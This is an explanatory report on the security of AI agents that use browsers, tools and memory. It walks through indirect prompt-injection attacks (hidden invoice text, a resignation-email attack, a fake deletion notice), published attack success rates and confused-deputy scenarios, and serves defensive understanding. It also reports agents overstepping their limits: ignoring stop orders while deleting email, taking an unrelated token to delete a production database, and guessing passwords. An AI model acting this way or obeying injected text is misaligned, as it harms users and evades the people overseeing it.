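# AI agents with browser, tool and memory access: visibility, control and the demand for predictability

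## What can an AI agent with a browser, tools and memory do?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. A language model on its own only generates text. It can draft an email to a supplier, but a person decides whether to send it. If the model is connected to the mailbox, it can send the email itself. Organizations now connect models to web browsers, accounting systems and stores of notes that last from one job to the next. Each connection makes the agent more useful but also gives it another way to do damage, so the people who grant access want to know what they will be able to see, what they can stop, and how consistently the agent will behave.

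The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent: the language model, outside tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent by how its steps are chosen. The model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task is running. In older office automation, a programmer fixed the sequence in advance, and anyone could read it before running the program.

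### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and presents it as the core of every agent. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the agent's actions, since the model itself executes nothing.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software executes, such as a database query, an email or a payment. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin says a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Kaptein and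 colleagues have seen runs of a handful of steps to thousands.

A model's context window is the text it can read at one step, up to a maximum size. Every result stays in the prompt, so a long job fills the window. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to represent it, a process called compaction. The agent can then continue with only what the shorter version preserved. If that version omits a condition the user set an hour earlier, nothing in the loop restores it.

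*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) models an agent and its environment as a tuple ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in, O the observations the agent can receive, M its memory, T its tools, and π its policy, the rule that picks the next action. At step t the agent receives Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ), where Φ converts the state of the environment into something the model can read, and Oₜ is only a part of Sₜ. For an agent in an accounts department, S includes the boxes on the loading bay, which the agent observes through a database entry that may be wrong.

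### An invoice, from mailbox to payment

Suppose an office has ordered 40 chairs for €6,000, under order number 4417. The supplier emails a PDF invoice for €6,180. A clerk has told the agent to match incoming invoices to their orders and prepare the payments. In an ordinary case like this, the agent might proceed as follows.

| Step | What happens | Access | Whose credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness fetches the email and puts the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the PDF into the context window | Tool | The agent's own mailbox account |
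| 2 | The model requests order 4417; the accounting system returns 40 chairs, €6,000 | Tool | The agent's own accounting account |
| 3 | The harness searches earlier notes and adds one from March: this supplier bills delivery separately | Memory | The agent's own account for the note store |
| 4 | The model opens the supplier's website to confirm the delivery and its price, €180 | Browser | The clerk's logged-in session |
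| 5 | The model requests a payment draft for €6,180 | Tool | The agent's own accounting account |
| 6 | The model reports that the draft is ready, and a manager releases the payment | None | The manager's bank login |

The fourth step differs from the others because the agent works in the clerk's own session on the supplier's website. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and submits forms, often in sessions that a person has already opened. The website usually cannot detect that the agent is acting instead of the clerk. The agent can do anything the clerk is allowed to do there, including changing the delivery address. In the accounting system, an administrator has given the agent its own account, so the administrator can set its rights separately and identify its entries afterwards.

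Many of the tool connections run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* defines as an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources and tools. A company can put an MCP server in front of its order database, and any agent that supports the protocol can call it. The sample request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog's announcement of the current version contains little more than a tool name ("search") and an argument ("otters"). For the chairs, it would be an order lookup and the number 4417. The current version also requires the tool's name in the header of each web request, so that a checkpoint between agent and server can refuse a call without parsing its contents. However, the standard doesn't make the tools behind it safe. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a confined area with limits on files and network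 access, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside this sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

Agent memory, the third kind of access, is information that software stores outside the model and puts back into the context window in later steps or sessions. For example, the note from March kept the agent from flagging a €180 discrepancy that a person had already explained. A wrong note would also have kept the agent from flagging it.

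The Payables Agent in Microsoft's accounting software Business Central is a commercial product fairly close to this example. It watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it has its own user identity, an administrator assigns its permissions, and it never posts an invoice without human approval. If it can't identify the supplier, it asks for help. It can create a new supplier record on instruction. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, that record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because accounts departments usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by telephone. Inside the accounting software, the agent works much as a person would. It reads captions and tooltips, chooses buttons and types into fields, without following steps fixed by a programmer.

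It is less clear whether the agent can do the matching in the chairs example. A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's overview lists purchase order matching as unsupported, but Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added it, together with three-way matching, which also compares the invoice with the record of goods received. The overview may be out of date.

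### One stream of text

By the fourth step, the context window in the chairs example holds the company's instructions, the clerk's request, a PDF that the supplier wrote, an old note and the text of a web page. The model reads all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the message should have. The model has learned to apply these weights only more or less reliably, so lower-priority text can still override higher-priority instructions.

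This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone hides an instruction in content the agent will read and the agent follows it as if it came from its user. The supplier's PDF might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number before matching. The clerk would not see it, but the model would process it like any other text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

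Engineers have fixed this kind of confusion before. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. A new signalling system in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a command into a form field that expects a name. Programmers now send the command and the name separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database never interprets the name as a command.

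David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent repair is available for current language models, because they have no built-in way to separate instructions from data and only predict the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, mark off the untrusted parts or scan for attacks, but he expects these measures to make injection harder without ending it. His argument is based on how the models work and doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a particular browser agent, which researchers measure separately. Still, it seems enough to show that an agent's design has to limit what the white line in the PDF could achieve, because nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore it.

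The oldest rule for doing that is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its present task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe two everyday breaches of this rule: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In the chair example, least privilege means the agent may read orders and create drafts but may not edit bank details or release money. The hidden line could still spoil a draft, but it couldn't redirect a payment on its own.

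David C relays a stricter version from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Taken literally, this would mean the agent couldn't draft any payment while the supplier's PDF is in its context, since suppliers can't draft payments in their customers' books. A designer would have to split the job between one component that reads the PDF and another that has no access to it.

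Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program. Applying it requires knowing what access the task needs. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, so an administrator who wants the job to succeed every time will be tempted to grant enough access for every path. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the point follows from letting a model choose the steps. The clerk's browser session is an extreme case, because it gives the agent either all of the clerk's rights on that site or none.

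### Seeing, stopping and foreseeing

An agent's visibility, controllability and predictability are easy to confuse. Visibility, which vendors usually call observability, is how well an operator can tell from records and signals what an agent did, with what authority and why. Controllability is how far the operator can limit, redirect, stop or undo what the agent does. Predictability is how well the operator can say beforehand what the agent will do and when it will fail.

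A user may be able to see what an agent is doing but not be able to stop it, as an accident in February 2026 showed. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks for its user, and told it to confirm before acting. It began rapidly deleting her messages. She could see this happening, but the messages she sent ordering it to stop had no effect, according to Krebs on Security (2026), which drew on screenshots she posted. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent because, as she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

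Visibility was good, at least of the deletions themselves, but her ability to control the agent depended on which room she was in. Predictability also failed, because the agent's good performance on a small inbox did not show how it would behave on a larger one. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the real inbox was too large for the pilot's safeguards, which were instructions in the prompt, and mentions "compaction effects". This fits Bolin's account, in which a larger inbox fills the context window, the software condenses the conversation, and the instruction to confirm first may be lost.

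Users of the Payables Agent can stop a task at any point, and a timeline records each step, but they can't know in advance which invoices the agent will get wrong. Microsoft warns that its account classifications and supplier matches can be inaccurate and tells users to review every draft. Users also can't see the agent's built-in instructions, which are in its code, according to a copy of Microsoft's FAQ from May 2026. An agent could also be predictable without being visible, for example if it booked every invoice from one supplier to the same account and kept no log.

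Controllability and observability are terms from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, where Rudolf Kalman introduced them in 1960. The textbook chapter *Introduction and definition of controllability* defines a system as controllable if some input can take it from any initial state to any final state. *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines a system as observable if its state can be worked out from measurements of its outputs over a finite time. Gilbert (1963) explained that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs can reveal.

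For a linear system, these are yes-or-no properties that an engineer can check by calculation. The industry uses the terms much more loosely. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, applies "runtime observability" to products that collect logs and measurements from running software, and a company can buy such a product with no assurance that the logs are enough to determine the agent's state. Some researchers are trying to apply the stricter ideas to language-model agents, which *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes as a recent effort. This report treats visibility and controllability as matters of degree.

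### Why organizations grant the access

Codex writes and edits code on a programmer's machine. OpenClaw's developers advertise that it clears inboxes, sends emails, manages calendars and checks travellers in for flights. Microsoft caps the Payables Agent at 500 invoices a day.

How much of this work agents do is harder to establish, and the figures from the summer of 2026 come from companies with an interest in them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the number above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads show that developers are building connections, but many are automatic re-downloads by build systems, so they are a poor measure of finished work. A more useful figure comes from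 Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which uses the protocol and sells software for monitoring other software. Parker said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on Honeycomb's service each month. Those agents can look things up in live company systems only because somebody gave them a login. Without one, the agent in the chairs example could explain how to match an invoice to an order, but the clerk would still have to do the matching.

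## What can go wrong when an agent browses with a person's logged-in accounts?

In the chairs example, the agent checked the delivery price on the supplier's website without receiving a password. The clerk had signed in earlier, and the website had stored a short string called a session cookie in the browser. The browser sends this cookie with every later request so that the clerk doesn't have to log in again on each page. The agent uses the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie. If the clerk has also signed in to webmail, the bank and the payroll service, the agent can reach those accounts too, unless the browser or the harness blocks it.

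### How the agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser holds each page both as a picture on the screen and as a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of the page's text, links, buttons and form fields. An agent can work from either or both. If it works from the picture, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at a given point, and the harness carries out the click and takes another screenshot. If it works from the tree, the model receives text and names the button or field to use. Either way, this is the ordinary agent loop with web pages as the tool results.

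Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Everything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation, including private details such as a colleague's salary. A page's DOM also contains things the user can't see. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes tests with malicious form fields hidden from human visitors, and with instructions in the web address or the title of a tab. A user watching the agent may therefore see an ordinary page while the model reads malicious content.

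### Why the browser's walls between sites don't help

Browsers have long defended against hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading the pages of another. If a person has a discussion forum open in one tab and their bank in another, a script on the forum can't read the account balance. Chrome reinforces this with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes.

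Both rules restrict the code inside web pages, but the agent acts outside the pages, with the user's access. Because the clerk can see the balance on the bank's page, the agent can read it, keep the number in its context window, and type it into a reply box on the forum. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script has crossed from one site to another. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's influence effectively bypasses Site Isolation.

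The browser can't simply forbid the agent from carrying information between sites, because that is much of what makes an agent useful. Parker gives the legitimate example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe on one site and adds them to a shopping cart on another.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with limited rights gets a trusted program to misuse its broader ones. A stranger who posts on the forum has no right to see the clerk's bank balance, but the agent does, so the stranger only has to post a message that the agent will read.

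### An attack in outline

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own testing of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. An attacker sends the user an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. To do this, the agent opens the inbox, and the attacker's email enters its context window. The model treats the instruction as though it came from the user, so the agent sends the resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

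The attacker in this example never had the user's password, and the user didn't click on anything suspicious. The mail service received a normal message from a valid session. An earlier test by Anthropic had a similar result. An email posing as a mailbox hygiene notice claimed that messages had to be deleted and that no further confirmation was needed, and Claude deleted the user's emails.

### How often attacks succeed

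Neither OpenAI's account nor Parker's includes a success rate. The published figures for browser agents come mostly from Anthropic, which has tested its own products since 2025. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise a failed attack, and which safeguards were on.

Before launching its browser agent in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in autonomous mode, where it asks for confirmation less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't report how many times it tried each case or whether the testers adapted their attacks. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still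 a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such a product without complete protection.

By November 2025 Anthropic had a harsher test, described in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. An automated attacker made 100 attempts per environment, trying and combining techniques already known to work. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks it encountered. The rate was 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones, according to the post's chart. The older safeguards barely lowered the rate for this model, so most of the gain came from better software around it. Even so, Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

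Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) has the most detailed figures. The tests used 129 environments not seen in training, with attacks by professional testers and 10 attempts at each. Ordinary code checked whether an attack had worked. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first with no safeguards and then in "auto mode", the company's strongest setting. In auto mode, one classifier scans incoming content for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both.

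| Model and date of test | Attempts | Adaptive attacker? | Success without new safeguards | Success with strongest safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases, tries per case not given | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 10 in each of 129 environments | Described as adaptive | 31.5% | 0.08% |
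| Mythos 5, July 2026 | Same | Same | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Same | Same | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, July 2026 | Same | Same | 0.93% | 0% |

The rows from different dates don't form a trend, because Anthropic changed the attacks. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but did far worse without safeguards, probably because the 2026 attacks are stronger. Comparisons within the July test are fairer, and there the more capable models weren't necessarily more resistant. Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, which Anthropic builds for its hardest technical work, about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. Settings also affect the results. The July rows are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting. When Anthropic switched this off, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 17.8%, but in a separate test on programming tasks the same change more than doubled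 the rate.

The zero results don't rule out successful attacks either. With ten attempts in each of 129 environments, there were 1,290 attempts, so the 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is a single success. Even if no attack succeeds in any of the 129 environments and real attacks resemble the test, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. It is also unclear how far the testers could adapt their attacks. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but describes a curated set of attacks, which may mean that nobody revised them against Opus 5 in particular.

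A related test in the same system card gave the attacker more opportunity. The model operated a whole computer screen, and the attacking software, which its makers had optimised directly against the 14 test scenarios, had 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in only one scenario. With incoming content scanned, but without the full auto mode, 0.25% of attempts still succeeded, or about 7 in 2,800. Anthropic argues that tests like this deliberately favour the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. That seems right for a stranger attacking one company, but the argument is less reassuring when the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

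Customers may also be using a configuration that Anthropic didn't test. Cowork always scans incoming content, so every user has at least one safeguard, but the July table has no figures for customers who have that scan without the rest of auto mode.

There is little independent evidence. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that compares how different vendors' models handle indirect prompt injection, using attacks from a competition in which people try to break the models. The benchmark covers more than browsers and tests the models without the protections that each vendor's browser adds. Anthropic reports that, on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against its Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan has ties to Anthropic, since it also supplies the attacking software for Anthropic's programming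 and screen tests.

### From one attempt to many

A small success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If attempts were independent, about 40 of the 129 environments would have seen at least one success in ten tries. Only 11 did, and in those 11 the attacks worked more than four times in ten on average. Gray Swan's results for the older Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, follow the same pattern. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. Independent attempts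 would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

This is probably because every attempt targets the same model. A trick the model reliably ignores will probably fail on the hundredth try too, while one that exploits a weakness may work almost every time. An attacker can also improve the odds by learning from each failure, and a vendor who notices the failures can reduce them by blocking the attacker or retraining the model.

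An average attack success rate can overstate or understate an organization's risk. Suppose 500 employees use the same agent to visit the same hostile page. A 1% rate suggests about five victims, but there might be hundreds if the page exploits a blind spot in the agent, or none if it doesn't.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface in tests from February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

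### The argument over a fix

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they don't separate instructions from data. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with a model they can only make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage. He advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and about filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

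He worries partly because of the history of SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. He thinks the same could happen with language models.

Two weeks later OpenAI agreed with him about the long run, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The company is more hopeful about staying ahead of attackers. It trained a language model to attack its own browser agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it. The attacking model then uses a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the instruction, several times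 if necessary. OpenAI uses the attacks that work to retrain the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning. Some of the attacks it discovered led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had found. But without attack success rates from before and after the retraining, nobody outside the company can judge how much safer Atlas became. The security experts Nolan (2025) consulted for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* said the risks were "a feature not a bug".

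OpenAI's advice to users is probably more useful to an organization than its account of the training. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's sessions, whenever a task doesn't require an account. It also recommends narrow requests, because a broad one, such as reviewing the inbox and doing whatever is needed, makes it easier for hidden instructions to redirect the agent.

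Google's design for Chrome relies more on structure, which is closer to what David C asks for. Parker describes a gating function that selects the origins relevant to the user's task and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If the task is to check a delivery price, the list would include the supplier's site but not the clerk's bank. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly.

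The origin list wouldn't help against the attack in OpenAI's resignation email example, because the whole attack takes place inside a mailbox that the agent has to read and write in. The critic might catch it, since a letter to the chief executive doesn't fit a request for an out-of-office reply. A subtler attack, such as changing a figure in a message the user did ask for, would be harder to spot from a description alone. The critic is also a language model, so its veto isn't guaranteed. Google Cloud tells business customers that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, which is more than Parker claims. The first version of the origin list was also simpler than the design and tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

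The 0% attack success rates followed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted them with OpenAI's statement from December. The improvement is real, and the 11.2% from 2025 is no longer the state of the art. But the new results don't refute David C, whose claim was about guarantees. Anthropic's safeguards consist of a better-trained model and two more classifiers, and none of these separates instructions from data the way a parameterised query does. The safeguards make successful attacks much rarer, at least for attacks like those in the test.

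There is no sign that the progress has reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests, though Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Models change quickly, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more in November. An organization therefore has to check that a published rate applies to the model and settings it uses.

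On its help page for the Chrome extension, Anthropic warns that the risk "is not zero" and strongly advises against using the agent in work accounts with sensitive company data or to manage financial accounts. Anthropic still sells the extension to businesses, and automatic approval is the default in its Cowork side panel, so the agent pauses only when a check flags something. In August 2025 the company blocked financial websites, but now the agent asks for permission before it opens one. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, has told clients to block AI browsers. The clerk's employer has to decide whether the supplier's website counts as sensitive. It probably does if the agent could change the delivery address or the payment details there.

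### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can misuse a login even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company grouped these with other unintended actions, some on US government websites, and judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organizations involved and withheld some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

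The Opus 5 system card describes another case, in which an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and started guessing passwords. Anthropic lists this among rarer cases of the model trying to get into a service illegitimately. An employee whose session had expired would normally log in again or ask for help. The incident suggests that ending an agent's session doesn't reliably stop it from trying to use the account.

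An agent can also cause problems through ordinary mistakes, without any misconduct. The agent in the chairs example might click a reorder button beside the invoice it was checking and buy another 40 chairs. It might type the clerk's home address into a field for the company's address, or paste an internal price into a chat window on the supplier's site. A website generally accepts a valid form from a valid session, and the supplier may ship the chairs before anyone notices. According to Anthropic's help page, the user is responsible for purchases the agent makes and messages it sends on their behalf.

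Attack success rates don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes that no attacker caused. An agent passes a prompt injection test if it ignores the hidden instruction, even if it then orders the wrong chairs. Only some of the safeguards against attacks also help with these mistakes. A scanner for hidden instructions won't prevent a mistake on an honest page, but a check on outgoing actions might still stop an unusual purchase.

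Parker presents confirmation requests as protection against both attackers and the model's own mistakes. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens a banking site or signs in with a stored password. Ordinary code identifies banking sites by checking them against a list. Before a purchase or a message, the agent will "try to pause" and either ask permission or hand the last step to the user. The clerk would then see a payment page with a filled cart and would have to notice that it contained 400 chairs instead of 40.

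## How do tool permissions turn an error into damage?

If the agent in the chairs example misreads an invoice but may only draft payments, the worst result is a bad draft. If it can also release payments, the same misreading costs the company money. How much damage an error does therefore depends on the agent's permissions, and the people who grant them don't always know how much they have allowed.

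### How an agent gets authority over other software

An agent usually shows another program what it is allowed to do with an access token, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request. The token's scopes define what it permits. A token for a mail service might have one scope for reading messages and another for sending them. If a request falls outside the scopes, the service refuses it, regardless of why the model made it. Most tokens work for anyone who presents them, so the service can't tell whether the right program is using one.

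A token lets an agent act through an account, and organizations can choose that account in several ways. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Whose name the records show |
|---|---|---|
| A service account for this agent alone | Whatever the administrator gives that account | The agent's |
| An employee's login or token | Everything the employee may do, unless scopes narrow it | The employee's |
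| One key that several agents or people share | Everything that any of them needs | The shared account's, whoever acted |
| An MCP server with its own account | Whatever the server's tools offer | Often only the server's |

An MCP server can hide how much authority an agent has. A server in front of the order database needs its own database login. If that login can delete orders but the server offers only a lookup tool, the agent can't delete anything. If a developer later adds a tool that runs any database command, every agent connected to the server can delete orders, even though nobody has changed an account or issued a new token.

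### Why grants come out too broad

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, found out that one of its tokens could be used to delete its production database. The company was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the accident to 24 April, during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking for help, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched the code for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

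In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that a single request deleted the live database and all the backups on the volume. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that Railway never warned PocketOS that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole programming interface, including the command to delete volumes. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the agent's mistaken request.

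This is Crane's account. PocketOS had also left the token where a programming agent could read it. The last available backup was three months old, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

Broad permissions are common partly because permissions that are too narrow cause trouble immediately. If the chairs agent lacks permission to read delivery records, the task fails, the clerk complains and the administrator adds the permission. An unneeded permission produces no error message or complaint. The services the agent connects to may also offer only coarse permissions, as Railway apparently did.

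Old permissions stay in place because an administrator who removes one risks breaking something, while leaving it causes no trouble until there is an accident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about keys that never expire and about programs that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. If such a program starts at nine and the administrator withdraws a permission at noon, the agent can keep using it until the program restarts.

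### The confused deputy in the purchasing department

The term "confused deputy" comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for debugging output. When a user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it didn't distinguish its own permissions from the user's.

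The May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical organization that lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

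The guidance doesn't name the tool, but suppose it converts currencies. The agent asks for an exchange rate, and the tool returns the rate along with a request to approve a payment. The attacker has no account in the finance system, but the agent does, and it submits the approval. The system confirms that the token is valid and that the procurement agent may approve payments.

The log correctly records that the procurement agent approved the payment at 10:42. Monitoring software detects nothing suspicious because the usual account is doing its usual work. An investigator would have to know that the request came from a currency converter to recognise the fraud, and a finance system would not normally record that. The other agents treat the approval as normal and act on it.

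The scenario combines two problems that need different fixes. If an attacker uses a stolen token to impersonate the agent, the organization can stop this by cancelling the token. Replacing the token doesn't help when the agent is a confused deputy, meaning it has been tricked into misusing its own access, because it will make the same bad request with the new token. The organization then has to narrow the agent's permissions or check where the request came from.

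The person misusing the agent can also be an employee. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider from outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes logs that the insider couldn't have deleted personally. An investigator may then have no firewall logs to examine.

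### When the tool is the problem

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which the tools' publishers write. A vague description can lead the model to misuse a tool by accident. Suppose the chairs agent has a tool described only as "removes an order from the list". The agent might use it to tidy its search results, which would cancel the order for the 40 chairs.

The agencies also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which could help an attacker who publishes a tool that competes with a legitimate one. A tool's results can also contain instructions to the model, so even an agent that never opens a web page can be exposed to indirect prompt injection.

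Some attackers publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, which the agencies call squatting. A developer may then install the wrong tool, or the agent may do so itself if it can load new software while it runs. The tool can do its advertised job while copying every invoice to the attacker.

A legitimate component can become dangerous later. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of a customer support agent that uses another company's scheduling component. The organization doesn't properly review the component's rights and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then reach account-management functions, because the agent relies on earlier permission checks instead of checking each request. The attacker can also move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates refunds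 from the scheduler, which was never meant to affect them.

Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* reports that OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, stored credentials as plain text, so any other program on the computer could read them. It also describes a potential attack through "skills", small programs that users write and share to help agents with particular tasks. An office worker who installs a skill for formatting reports may be giving a stranger's program access to the computer that holds those credentials.

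### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

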